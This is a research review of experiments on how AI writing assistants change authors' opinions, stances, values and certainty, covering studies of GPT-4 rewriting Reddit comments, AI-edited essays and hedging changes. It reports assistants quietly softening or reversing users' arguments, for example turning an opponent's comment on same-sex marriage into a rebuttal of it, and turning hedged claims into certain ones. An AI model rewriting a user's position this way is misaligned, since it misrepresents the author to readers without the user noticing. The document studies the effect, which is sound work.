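Biased scanning is a change in which arguments come to mind. The idea goes back to experiments by Irving Janis and Bert King in the 1950s, which Festinger and Carlsmith summarise. People who improvised a speech for a view they disagreed with moved further towards it than people who heard the speech or read out a prepared one. Janis and King believed the speakers had convinced themselves by thinking up new arguments. In *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, Greenwald (1969) describes biased scanning as a temporary motivation to look for arguments on the assigned side.

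To check whether this could explain their own result, Festinger and Carlsmith recorded what the students told the next participant. Raters found the students paid $1 no more persuasive or inventive than those paid $20. In *The Role of Biased Scanning in Counterattitudinal Advocacy*, people preparing to argue against their own view mostly chose arguments against it when they had time for only half the material, but began with arguments that supported it when they had time for all of it. A biased assistant supplies writers with one-sided arguments, so they don't need to look for them.

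The three explanations lead to different expectations about who should change their mind:

| | Someone who accepts no suggestions | Someone warned about the bias | Someone who feels free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive dissonance | Shifts only if their own sentences conflict with their view | Shifts less if the warning gives them an excuse for what they wrote | Shifts more, because they have no excuse |
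| Self-perception | Shifts only if their own sentences lean towards the assistant's side | Shifts less if they put the text down to the assistant | Shifts more, because free choices reveal more about a person's views |
| Biased scanning | Can shift even if their text does not change | Shifts about as much, unless the warning makes them think of counterarguments | Shifts about as much as someone under pressure |

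### What the existing data can separate

The opinion shift among people who accepted no suggestions seems to favour biased scanning, since they put none of the assistant's words under their own names. But someone who rejected every suggestion could still have written a one-sided essay, and then dissonance or self-perception could also explain the shift. Researchers could check by looking only at people who accepted no suggestions and whose essays did not move towards the assistant's side. If their opinions still shifted, biased scanning would be the best of the three explanations.

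In 1969, Greenwald found that opinions can shift before people write anything. In the main experiment, 50 students learned that they would write an essay in favour of either a general or a specialised college education. They first judged ten arguments and then gave their opinion, but never wrote the essay. On a scale from 0 to 20, where higher numbers favoured specialised education, students assigned to defend it averaged 12.0, and those assigned to defend general education averaged 9.4. Students who expected to argue against their own view also judged the two sides' arguments more evenly than students who expected to defend it.

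These students had nothing of their own to justify or to infer an opinion from, so the result is hard to explain by either dissonance or self-perception. It may not fully apply to autocomplete, however. The students had a reason to take the assigned side's arguments seriously, whereas someone who rejects a suggestion may be thinking of replies to it, which could even push their opinion away from the assistant's side.

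The failed warnings are less informative because all three theories could explain them. Biased scanning would roughly predict the failure, since the arguments would already be in people's minds. Dissonance and self-perception would also predict little benefit if writers believe, as P7 did, that they only accepted sentences they agreed with, because a warning would then give them no reason to blame the assistant for their text.

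None of the autocomplete experiments varied how free people felt to refuse, but a 1967 study did. *Decision freedom as a determinant of the role of incentive magnitude* reports that when people felt free to refuse to argue against their own view, smaller payments changed their attitudes more, while larger payments had this effect when they felt less free. People using autocomplete feel very free to refuse suggestions and get nothing extra for accepting them. If dissonance or self-perception causes their opinions to shift, the feeling of control that reassures them may make the shift larger.

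### Telling dissonance and self-perception apart

Dissonance theory and self-perception theory are especially hard to separate because they often predict the same change in opinion. In two experiments in the early 1970s, researchers tried to separate them by reminding some people of their original view when they wrote an essay against it. The researchers assumed that with a reminder, opinions would change more if dissonance was the cause and less if self-perception was. One experiment supported self-perception and the other dissonance.

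In 1975, Greenwald argued that each theory could just as easily have led to the opposite prediction. A reminder of the original view might make it harder to change, so dissonance would change it less. The reminder might also make the essay look like stronger evidence of a change of heart, just as a priest known for opposing abortion would seem an especially committed convert if he joined a rally in favour of it. Greenwald concluded that opinion ratings could not show which theory was right, but thought that physical signs of dissonance might.

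*Dissonance and self-perception* (1977) suggests that each theory may be right about different people. In its experiment, some participants could blame any tension they felt on something outside the task. Among them, people who had argued for a position they rejected did not change their attitudes, as expected if discomfort causes the change, but people who had argued for a position they found acceptable still did, which fits self-perception better.

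The writers in the interviews mostly accepted suggestions they already found acceptable, so self-perception seems to explain much of autocomplete's effect on writers better than dissonance does. This inference is based on 19 interviews and an experiment without AI, so it needs a direct test.

Researchers could first record people's opinions, including which positions they find acceptable, and then randomly assign them to several groups. One group would write about the issue with a biased assistant. Another would see the same suggestions at the same pace while typing something unrelated. If both groups' opinions shifted equally, reading the arguments would be enough to explain the change. Researchers could also require some of the writers to accept a fixed number of suggestions and let the rest refuse any they wanted. If those who could refuse shifted more, that would support dissonance or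 self-perception as an explanation.

The researchers could separate those two by telling some of the free writers that flickering text on the screen tends to make people tense. If this removed the shift, dissonance would be the more likely cause. But the comparison would need enough people who accept suggestions they disagree with, and autocomplete users refuse those suggestions most readily.

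## Do ordinary assistants change an author's position and values?

In the autocomplete experiments, researchers secretly instructed the assistant to argue for one side. Most people who want help with a letter or a comment use an assistant with no such instruction, and two papers from 2026 tested what these ordinary assistants do to an author's text. Shahid and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite online comments about same-sex marriage and Islam. Abdulhai and colleagues studied essays on money and happiness, essays on self-driving cars, and scientific peer reviews. Both teams found that an ordinary assistant can change what an author argues. In the comments, this happened almost entirely to authors on one side, and in the essays it depended heavily on what people asked the assistant to do.

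### Making comments "constructive"

In the first part of the experiment, 234 people in India and the United States replied to one of two Reddit threads. One asked opponents of same-sex marriage for their reasons, and the other asked why people dislike Islam. GPT-4 then rewrote every reply to make it constructive. The researchers told the model each writer's country and position on the issue. Another 51 people each wrote two comments, chose or wrote instructions for GPT-4, and could ask for new versions until they were satisfied. Together, the two groups produced 336 pairs of original and rewritten comments.

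GPT-4's versions appealed less to tradition, security and conformity, and more to universalism and benevolence. The changes were especially large for opponents of same-sex marriage. The table gives each value's share of all passages that expressed a value.

| Value | All comments, own words | All comments, rewritten | Opponents of same-sex marriage, own words | Opponents of same-sex marriage, rewritten |
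|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 10.0% | 5.0% | 29.9% | 9.4% |
| Security | 18.2% | 10.6% | 14.4% | 3.1% |
| Conformity | 6.3% | 2.4% | 12.4% | 3.1% |
| Universalism | 29.6% | 42.7% | 16.9% | 44.5% |
| Benevolence | 12.1% | 21.2% | 8.0% | 22.7% |

In comments by opponents of Islam, security fell from 38.4% to 17.8% and universalism rose from 22.9% to 43.8%. Supporters' comments changed much less. The only reliable change for supporters of same-sex marriage was a rise in benevolence from 9.6% to 18.8%, and supporters of Islam showed no reliable change.

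GPT-4 must have removed or replaced many of the appeals to tradition. Because these figures are shares, adding sentences about equality would also have lowered the share for tradition, but lowering it from 29.9% to 9.4% that way would have made the comments about three times as long. The rewrites were only a quarter longer on average. They were also harder to read. The estimated schooling a reader needs, calculated with a readability formula, rose from an average of 7.9 years to 15.4.

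When a rewrite changed the values in an opponent's comment, it usually changed the stance too, and in 91% of cases the comment moved towards a neutral or supportive position. Supporters' comments did not change in this way. The 91% includes everything from a slight softening to a complete reversal, and it depends on the researchers' own reading of the comments.

### One comment before and after

One Indian participant wrote that India should not legalize same-sex marriage, arguing that nature made only two genders, that marriage is for having children, and that legalization would harm the country's heritage and culture.

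GPT-4's version opens with the argument that marriage is "not exclusively meant for procreation", since couples who do not or cannot have children may still marry. The next argument is that legalization "wouldn't necessarily impact India's culture or heritage" because it only extends legal rights to all citizens. The version ends with the claim that biology has shown there are more than two genders.

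The assistant turned each of the participant's reasons into a claim to rebut. The result reads like a reply from someone else in the thread, and it no longer answers the original question of why people oppose same-sex marriage. If the participant had posted it, they would have publicly argued for the opposite of their own view.

GPT-4 could have made the comment more constructive without doing this. For example, it could have written: "I respect people who see this differently, but I believe marriage exists so that a man and a woman can have children. I also worry about what legalization would do to our culture, so I don't think India should allow it."

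### How much of the change did the request cause?

Some comments could not be as respectful, fact-based and balanced as the prompt required unless their claims changed. An American participant wrote that Muslims condone terrorism and that Islam is prone to violence. It is hard to imagine a respectful, fact-based version of the first claim. GPT-4 wrote instead that most Muslims seek peace and that people should address the causes of extremism. A human editor with the same instructions might have made a similar change or told the author that the claim was the problem.

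The request for balance probably doesn't explain the whole change, however. Some supporters were hostile too. One American wrote that people who oppose same-sex marriage have nothing better to do than judge others and be angry all the time. The request should have made supporters' comments more neutral as well, but the researchers found that their stances did not change.

The researchers had also asked half of the first group to write a constructive comment without AI. These people's comments were almost indistinguishable from those of people who had not been asked, both on measures such as politeness and length and when GPT-4 compared them in pairs. So those who were asked did not seem to think the request called for a very different kind of comment. Those measures did not cover stance, so this is weak evidence about it, and some participants may have ignored the request.

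A more direct test would have GPT-4 correct only the grammar of the same comments. If opponents' stances still moved, the word "constructive" could not be the cause. The 51 people who chose their own instructions provide a partial check, but the main results combine their comments with everyone else's, and the menu they chose from also listed qualities of constructive comments.

### Which version did readers prefer?

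Shahid and colleagues then showed pairs of comments to 180 other people, who did not know how the comments had been written. Each reader saw comments by people from their own country who shared their stance, and chose the version closer to their own values.

Overall, readers chose GPT-4's rewrite over the original about 60% of the time. Among Americans, supporters of same-sex marriage chose the rewrite 68.4% of the time, while opponents chose the original 56.9% of the time. American supporters of Islam chose the rewrite 75% of the time, while opponents chose the original 53% of the time. The pattern was weaker in India, where opponents of same-sex marriage chose the original 52.5% of the time and opponents of Islam had no clear preference.

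Even American opponents of same-sex marriage chose the rewrite 43% of the time, which would be surprising if nearly all the rewrites had reversed the author's position. Many rewrites were probably milder versions of the original view, or readers may have cared about tone as well as position. One Indian reader who opposed Islam preferred comments that mentioned bad behaviour by some Muslims but warned against stereotyping. GPT-4's version may have been closer to such a reader's considered view than an angry comment was.

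But these readers were judging strangers' comments. The original commenters did not take part in this comparison, so it can't show whether they would have been willing to sign the new versions.

### More neutral essays about money

Abdulhai and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify essays on whether money leads to happiness as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the 27 heavy users of the assistant, GPT-4o mini, than among the 45 people who had no assistant.

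This is a relative increase. If 30 in every 100 essays written without AI were neutral, about 51 in every 100 essays by heavy users would be neutral, not 99.

Participants chose how much to use the assistant, so the heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would avoid this problem, because access was randomly assigned. But if the assistant affected only the heavy users, the increase across all 55 would be about half the increase among heavy users. In the example above, neutral essays would rise from 30% to about 40%, a difference too small to distinguish reliably from chance with 100 participants.

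The paper prints the conversations behind two of the neutral essays, and in both the user asked for something close to neutrality. One user asked for ideas, then for an introduction arguing that people need money for basic needs but that money alone cannot bring true happiness. The assistant may have influenced this thesis, since its list of ideas had already mentioned that money matters less once people have met their basic needs, which would make this a case of reactive writing. The other user asked for an "objective" opening, then a more "subjective" passage, and then a paragraph that treated both fairly. The assistant did not turn a clear yes or no into a neutral answer in either conversation.

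What counts as neutral here is also debatable, because "yes, up to a point" is a position too. One participant who wrote without AI argued that money can bring happiness to some people if they use it for real needs. A judge could classify an essay like this as neutral or as arguing that money brings happiness, depending on how they define neutral.

Heavy AI users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote without AI did, but they were about as satisfied with the results. So people may be willing to sign a text that doesn't sound like them. The voice ratings don't show whether heavy users agreed with what their essays said.

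### Editing essays written before ChatGPT

In their other test, Abdulhai and colleagues compared AI revisions of 86 student essays on self-driving cars with the students' own revisions, so the results don't depend on who chose to use AI. The AI revisions came from GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, all small models that have newer successors.

Not all five instructions to the models matched their labels. The paper calls one set of revisions "minimal edits", but the prompt told the model to "rewrite this essay" and keep to a similar word count, so a model could replace every sentence and still follow the prompt. The grammar instruction, which told the model to revise the essay "for grammar", was closer to its label.

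To measure changes in meaning, the researchers used embedding models, which turn a text into a list of hundreds of numbers. Texts with similar content get similar lists. The researchers treated these numbers as coordinates, reduced them to the two dimensions along which the essays varied most, and drew an arrow from each draft to its revision. The arrows for the students' revisions were short and pointed in many directions. The arrows for the AI revisions were longer, mostly pointed the same way, and ended in an area where there were no student essays.

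A second measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares how often each word appears in two texts. It is zero if both texts use the same words equally often and highest if they share no words. The students' own revisions scored between about 0.2 and 0.3. When asked for a general revision, Claude Haiku averaged 0.48, and many of GPT-5 mini's revisions scored above 0.7. When asked for minimal edits, every model averaged at least 0.57, so Claude Haiku changed the vocabulary more in its minimal edits than in its general revisions.

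Requests to fix grammar had a much smaller effect when the models saw only the essay. On one embedding map, the average shift was between 0.010 and 0.013. When the models also received an expert's comments on the draft, the shift was about three times as large for GPT-5 mini (0.042) and Gemini (0.033). Those comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so they gave the models reasons to change the content. The paper's claim that models significantly alter meaning even in grammar edits refers to the version with comments. The smaller figures are more relevant to someone who pastes in a letter and asks for grammar corrections.

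### Can these measures separate meaning from style?

Word counts can't show whether an argument has changed sides. "The benefits do not outweigh the drawbacks" and "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" contain the same words, so a score that measures changes in word counts would be zero. A student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars do not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America is not ready for them. In a grammar edit, Claude Haiku changed this to say that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America is not ready, which no longer makes sense. Replacing "perks" with "benefits" would raise the score, but the reversal would not affect it.

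Embeddings take word order into account, but they can also reflect a text's formality, length and examples. If a model made every essay more formal without changing any conclusions, the arrows could still all point the same way. The arrows are therefore good evidence that the models edit differently from students and more like one another, but weaker evidence that the models change people's positions.

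Changes in style can also affect an author's position. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that AI rewrites of personal stories made the narrators seem more distant from their own experiences. In its example, changing "I can't stop crying" to "I cannot stop crying" preserves the fact but makes it feel less immediate. The rewrites also tended to replace narrators' explicit reasoning with abstract interpretation. Similarly, the models' general revisions of the essays on self-driving cars contained 40% to 60% fewer pronouns than the drafts. If a model made "my faith teaches that nobody is beyond mercy" impersonal, it might also remove the appeal to faith.

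Human readers can judge meaning more directly, but they don't always agree either. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), models polished claims from academic papers with instructions to preserve their meaning. Annotators agreed that changes in meaning were uncommon but disagreed about which claims had changed.

The essays that Abdulhai and colleagues print in full show some changes in position that neither measure could identify. One student concluded that self-driving cars would be "more of a hindrance to society than a help", and kept that sentence when revising the essay. In its grammar edit, GPT-5 mini wrote that they are "likely" to be a hindrance "in the near term", and added that cautious testing should continue. The edited essay still argues against self-driving cars, but it makes its author seem open to them in the future.

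In another essay, on self-driving cars, the student and the model revised the draft's position in opposite directions. The draft began with a car accident that had injured a roommate's friends, weighed both sides, and ended with the student wary of the cars and unwilling to buy one. After reading the expert's comments, the student clearly opposed making the cars popular. GPT-5 mini's general revision kept the refusal to buy one but supported "continued development and careful integration" of the technology. An expert who asks for a clearer thesis can't predict which position a model's revision will take.

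Abdulhai and colleagues say that the edits moved essays towards support for self-driving cars, but they base this on examples rather than a count of how many essays changed sides. Not all the examples fit, since GPT-5 mini's general revision of the essay about hindrance remained opposed to the cars and argued the case more fully. Models may more easily change a position that the author has left vague, although GPT-4 changed some very explicit positions in the comments about same-sex marriage.

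### Why do the changes go in this direction?

One possible explanation is that models have values of their own, in the limited sense that their answers lean consistently in certain directions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. They scored every model and person on each of Schwartz's ten values.

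The more advanced models were similar to one another and unlike any national population. The greatest distance between two human groups in the survey was 0.484, and most models were further than that from the country they most resembled. Prompts describing different situations, such as strong social norms or economic pressure, easily changed how much the models favoured power, stimulation and hedonism, but hardly affected universalism or benevolence. This may help explain why GPT-4 kept adding appeals to equality and care even when its input showed that the author opposed same-sex marriage.

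However, the models' top values don't match the changes in the comments very well. For four of the six OpenAI models whose profiles the paper lists, neither universalism nor benevolence was in the top three. The most common top values were stimulation, hedonism and self-direction, which GPT-4 did not noticeably add to the comments.

Models can rank care for others last. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, gave three models 5,728 real dilemmas from Reddit advice forums, such as whether to move to a city or stay in a small town. They identified the main value behind each option and calculated how often each model chose each value when it conflicted with another. All three chose "benevolence and connection" least often, and preferred "exploration and growth" to it.

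The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because benevolence meant different things in each. In the dilemmas it included loyalty to a partner or friend, whereas in the comments it meant concern for other people's welfare. A model could encourage someone to put their career before a friendship and also defend a minority's right to marry. In both studies, models also gave relatively little weight to security. GPT-4 removed appeals to it from the comments, and the models' responses to the dilemmas favored growth over "security and stability". Together, the results suggest that the direction of change depends partly on the task and can't be predicted from a single ranking of a model's values.

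Safety training may be a better explanation for the comments. Shahid and colleagues point out that developers train models to avoid prejudice and exclusion, and arguments against same-sex marriage or Islam can easily look like either. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of the Swedish election, also notes that patterns which look ideological often come from safety policies, such as when an assistant will discuss a policy but refuses to write a short persuasive post about it. Unlike a refusal, a rewrite can change the user's argument without the user noticing.

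Safety training of this kind can't explain why a model would favour self-driving cars, since neither side of that debate attacks a minority. The models may tend to recommend careful, regulated progress. Researchers could test these explanations by having models rewrite comments on a wider range of topics, including taxes and other issues on which neither side is likely to seem prejudiced. Newer models may also behave differently from GPT-4, which did not reason before answering. Zhang and colleagues found that when models did so, their answers moved slightly towards conservation and achievement.

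### The case for civil rewriting

*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested whether help with tone could improve online conversations about a divisive political issue. In some conversations, one person had an assistant that suggested messages, which they could accept, change or ignore. Their partners rated these conversations more highly, and both people became more willing to let political opponents express and promote their views. Neither person changed their position on the issue.

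*AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) also found benefits in small groups that discussed controversial political topics and could regroup between rounds. When the assistant's suggestions focused on good relations within the group, people's messages stayed positive even if their views were far from the other members' views.

*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) found that political comments have become more polarized in content but more civil in tone since ChatGPT appeared. Even comments that the researchers classified as human-written became more civil. Many other things changed over the same period, and a classifier can mistake AI text for human writing, so ChatGPT may not explain all of the change. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI makes public debate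 neutral.

These findings don't show whether civil rewriting preserves an author's position. Argyle and colleagues found that people's policy views stayed the same, but an assistant can soften what someone says without changing their views. To rule that out, researchers would need to compare each person's messages with what they believe.

Some of the benefits may also depend on changing the author's position. Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025), in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, used a language model to vary the arguments that people in the US and the UK responded to. Better justification, a more respectful tone and greater willingness to compromise together made a high-quality response 1.6 to 2 times as likely. They made people more open to other viewpoints but did not change their political attitudes. An assistant can often improve an author's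 tone and explain their reasons more clearly without changing what they are arguing for. But if a letter writer believes the state should never execute anyone, adding a willingness to compromise would misrepresent her, even if it got her a better reply.

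## Does AI make an author sound more certain or less?

The neutral essays about money and the softened comments about same-sex marriage suggest that AI makes people sound less committed to their views. But in a much larger study, Röttger and colleagues had people in the UK write about politics with and without AI, and readers thought the same people sounded more extreme and more confident when they had used AI.

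### How readers saw the writers

The 1,501 writers each responded to three political propositions, such as one calling for compulsory COVID-19 vaccination. They wrote their own paragraph and also received an AI-generated one, which they could edit. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o generated it from the writer's agreement rating, list of reasons or full paragraph. A separate group of 10,017 readers then rated both versions blind on the 29 attributes.

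| What readers rated | Average change with AI, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| How extreme the writer's political opinion seemed | +4.5 |
| How confident the writer seemed | +7.8 |
| How open the writer seemed to changing their mind | −0.8 |
| Hope | +9.1 |
| Anger | −3.7 |
| How informative the paragraph was | +23.4 |

The rise in confidence is about a third of a standard deviation. The change in openness is too small to matter much. These figures leave out the 16% of cases in which writers clearly preferred their own paragraph, since those writers would be unlikely to publish the AI version. Including these cases gives similar results.

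When people wrote with AI, they seemed to hold stronger views but to be less angry about them. The study of Reddit comments after ChatGPT's release similarly found more polarized content and less hostility. Someone who measured only tone could wrongly conclude that AI had made these writers more moderate.

The writers who sounded least confident on their own changed most. Those whose own paragraphs sounded less confident than 90% of the others gained 18.3 points in rated confidence with AI, while those above 90% gained only 2.6. Some of this difference would appear even if AI had no effect, since extreme ratings tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. But that can't explain why confidence ratings also varied less overall for the AI-assisted paragraphs. AI seems to have brought hesitant writers closer to the confident ones.

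All three models changed readers' impressions in much the same way, and the writer's input mattered more than the choice of model. Across the 20 attributes with a 100-point scale, the average change was 10.5 points when the model had only the writer's rating and 10.2 when it had their reasons. When the model had the full paragraph, the average change was 6.0 points if it was told to "improve" the paragraph and 4.8 if it was told to "rewrite" it.

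The rise in extremity was largest when the model worked from a list of reasons. Such a list usually leaves out the writer's doubts, so the model can't preserve them. Writers who want an assistant to reflect their doubts therefore need to include them in their notes.

### Which changes did writers accept?

Writers edited the AI version in only 23% of cases, and most of their edits were minor. In 63% of cases, they preferred the AI version to their own paragraph for explaining their opinion to someone. In 52% of those cases, or about a third of all cases, they said the AI version reflected their opinion better.

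The writers may have edited so little partly because editing takes effort and they had little at stake. Someone about to publish a letter in a local newspaper might read it more carefully. Laziness is a less likely explanation for their preference for the AI version, since they had already finished their own paragraphs and could choose either one without extra work.

The researchers also asked writers to rate, from 0 to 100, how acceptable various changes would be. Making their writing clearer scored 80.8 and making it more informative scored 72.5, but making their political opinion seem more extreme scored only 35.0. Writers also generally disliked the idea of AI changing how their emotions or background came across.

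Writers were more comfortable with seeming confident than with seeming extreme, but readers who thought a writer was confident also tended to think the writer was extreme (a correlation of 0.60, where 1 would be a perfect match). A writer who accepts a more confident version may therefore unintentionally accept one that seems more extreme. Warning writers about unwelcome changes did not make them edit more or choose the AI version less often.

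### Did readers trust the AI-assisted writers more?

To measure trust, Röttger and colleagues gave 802 new readers 20p with each paragraph they read. Readers could keep the money or pass some of it to the paragraph's author, who would supposedly receive three times that amount and could send some back. The researchers had fixed the returns in advance, but the readers did not know this, and the money was real.

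On average, readers passed an author 1.56p more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. The difference was 0.58p when AI had changed readers' impressions of the author only a little, and 2.49p when it had changed them a lot.

Persuasion showed a similar pattern. Another 7,996 readers gave their opinions before and after reading paragraphs on several propositions. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved their opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than the unassisted ones did. This advantage rose to 2.87 points when AI had changed impressions a lot, but was not detectable when it had changed them only a little.

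The researchers conclude that AI which distorts more earns the extra trust and persuades people. But they measured distortion as the average change across 20 attributes, including how clear and informative the paragraph was. The changes were also largest when the writer's own paragraph was weak. Readers may have trusted and believed the better paragraph more, whether or not it sounded more certain. To isolate the effect of certainty, researchers could show readers two versions of the same paragraph that differ only in words like "perhaps" and "clearly".

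### Why do other studies find more neutral text?

Like the essays about money, those in *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) seem to conflict with the UK study. In that paper, 63.4% of the essays models wrote from a debate question alone took a strong stance, compared with 76.1% of essays by people.

Three hypotheses could explain the difference. The model may take a stronger stance when its input shows which side the author is on. Human readers and AI judges may judge the same text differently. Or AI may strengthen some views and weaken others, so the result depends on which views a study includes. No study has tested these hypotheses against each other, but each has some supporting evidence.

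### Did the model know the author's side?

In the UK study, the model always received at least a number showing how far the writer agreed, while the models in the study by Kim and colleagues received only a question. Asking whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness gives a model no reason to favour either side, so a balanced answer is a sensible default. If the model also receives the user's opinion that they are, its task is to argue for that opinion.

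Models do follow a user's lead. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compared ten models' answers when a question assumed one side of a political issue and when it assumed the other, and found an average difference of 1.14 points on a five-point scale. The Reddit study also found that comments with signs of AI help moved towards the position of the post they were answering.

Models may also exaggerate a stance when the prompt states it. Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, gave nine models 112 debate propositions and told them to write a short argument for each from one of five stances, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". The same model then read each argument, without seeing the original instruction, and chose the stance it expressed. All nine models turned moderate stances into strong ones more often than the reverse. GPT-5.4 classified about 82% of the arguments it had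 written from a plain "agree" or "disagree" as strong versions of the same stance.

That figure probably overstates the effect on an author. The study had no baseline of text people wrote in their own words, and a person who writes under 100 words giving only reasons for agreeing may also sound as if they agree strongly. Part of the change came from how the model read the arguments.

Telling a model the author's position doesn't always make the text stronger, either. Shahid and colleagues told GPT-4 each commenter's position on same-sex marriage, and it still softened or reversed the opponents' comments. But they had also asked for balance, so stating the author's position may strengthen a text only when the rest of the request doesn't favor moderation.

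### Did people or a model judge the text?

People judged the paragraphs in the UK study, while GPT-4o classified the essays about money and a Gemini model classified the debate essays. If AI models rate writing as cautious when people would rate it as certain, the studies could reach different results even for identical texts.

There is some evidence that AI and human judges differ. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.63 between AI and human ratings of how far each of 100 political texts leaned left or right. Liu and colleagues also had nine people read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about whether society should abandon AI. An individual reader matched the majority's choice 74% of the time, and GPT-5.4 matched it 47%.

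But not all of GPT-5.4's errors support this hypothesis. When it had written a text from a plain "disagree", most human readers saw ordinary disagreement, while GPT-5.4 classified the text as strong disagreement. That error would make AI text look more extreme. The researchers also noticed that models sometimes mistook a cautious supporting argument for opposition, which could make AI text look more neutral. With only one proposition, it is hard to know which error is more common.

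AI judges may also be better than these results suggest. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the text-labelling tasks from 14 political science papers and found that recent models agreed with trained coders about as often as the coders agreed with each other. Most disagreements between the models and the coders were over texts that the coders also disagreed about. The in-between essays about money may well be texts like that.

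The judge's mistakes could explain the gap between human and AI writing only if they differed between the two groups of essays. That could happen if AI text concedes points to the other side more often and the judge treats every concession as neutrality. Human readers have a different bias. The UK readers tended to rate clear writers as more extreme, and AI made paragraphs clearer.

### Which view was the author expressing?

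An assistant that favours one side of an issue will strengthen the arguments of people on that side and weaken those of people on the other. It will therefore seem to make authors more extreme or more neutral depending on whose texts the researchers collected.

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked language models to improve human-written posts on contested topics without changing their meaning. They used classifiers to score each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and looked only at rewrites that stayed on the author's side. One model, Gemma 3 12B, moved posts towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism. On feminism, for example, supporters would tend to sound more supportive and opponents less opposed.

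Political bias may not be the whole reason. The topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so a habit of positive language could produce some of the same pattern. The models' bias in rewriting also correlated only moderately (0.41) with the opinions in their answers to direct questions. On atheism, their direct answers were favourable, but their rewrites tended to move people's posts against it.

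The comments about same-sex marriage fit this hypothesis best, because opponents' stances softened and supporters' did not. A result from Liu and colleagues also fits. When they told GPT-5.4 to agree that society should abandon AI, human readers thought all 20 of its arguments were against abandoning AI.

The UK study's main results provide little evidence on whether both sides became more extreme, because they average over equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning propositions. A rise of 4.5 points could mean that both sides became somewhat more extreme, or that one side became much more extreme while the other softened slightly. The Reddit study found that both liberal and conservative users moved away from the centre, which a bias towards one side would not produce.

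### An experiment that could decide

The table shows how closely these explanations overlap in the existing studies.

| Study | What the model had | Who judged the stance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues | The writer's rating, reasons or paragraph | Human readers | More extreme |
| Liu and colleagues | A proposition and a stance | The model that wrote the text | More extreme |
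| Kim and colleagues | A question | A different AI model | Fewer strong stances |
| Abdulhai and colleagues, essays on money | Whatever the user typed | A different AI model | More neutral |
| Tsirtsis and colleagues | A complete post | Classifiers | Towards one side, depending on the topic |
| Shahid and colleagues | A complete comment and the author's position | The researchers | Opponents more neutral, supporters unchanged |

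What the model had to work with seems to best explain the gap between the UK paragraphs and the debate essays, while the author's view better explains the comments about same-sex marriage. The choice of judge probably matters less than either, although it could matter a lot for essays near the middle.

To test all three, researchers could recruit people on both sides of about 20 moral questions, including some on which models lean one way and some on which they don't. Each person would record how strongly they held their view and then write a paragraph. A model would write about the same question from one of three randomly assigned prompts: the question alone, the question with the person's side and its strength, or the question with their full paragraph. Human readers and an AI judge would rate every text on the same scale without knowing its source.

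If the result depends mostly on what the model is given, AI text should be milder than the person's own words when the model has only the question, and stronger when it is also told the person's side. The human judges and the AI judge should both find this pattern, for writers on both sides. If the result depends mostly on who is judging, the human judges and the AI judge should disagree about the same texts. If it depends mostly on the writer's view, the model should strengthen one side's claims and weaken the other's, even when it has the writer's full paragraph. The researchers would need to separately count texts that switched sides, because an average could make a complete reversal look like moderation.

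### Does AI editing remove hedges or add them?

An author can also sound more certain without taking a more extreme position. "The death penalty may not deter crime" and "The death penalty does not deter crime" are on the same side, but the second needs much better evidence. *From Writing Advice to Manuscript Governance* (2026) draws on the linguist Ken Hyland's work to argue that words such as "may" and "suggests", which linguists call hedges, can be part of the claim itself.

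In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase or rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. In one example, a report gave lung disease as one possible explanation for a feature on an X-ray, and the model's paraphrase stated that lung disease was the cause. Most of the models raised the certainty of a sentence 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, but Llama 3.3 lowered certainty more often than it raised it in the radiology reports.

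The changes were most common when the researchers asked for a newspaper style. Between 44% and 75% of those rewrites differed in certainty from the original, compared with 24% of real news reports about the same findings. The comparison is imperfect because journalists had more context and different aims. Still, imitation of science journalism doesn't seem to fully explain the changes.

Repeated paraphrasing can make the problem worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. A letter could lose its hedges in the same way if its author keeps asking for new versions, though nobody has tested this with moral writing.

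GPT-5.4 mini rated these changes, and its ratings were closer to the average human rating than a typical person's were. But people agreed only weakly with one another about which of two sentences sounded more certain, so any single rating deserves some caution.

Several smaller findings also suggest that AI makes writing sound more certain. *Paper Pilot* (2026) reports that, in a preliminary test with invented data, two models asked to polish scientific paragraphs strengthened the claims in all 45 revisions. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) found that summaries by most models made broader claims than the original papers, although those by Claude models did not. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) reports that when doctors changed the hedging in AI-drafted notes, they made 3,440 sections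 less certain and 2,516 more certain. They left the hedging unchanged in about 90% of sections, either because they found most of it acceptable or because they did not check it closely.

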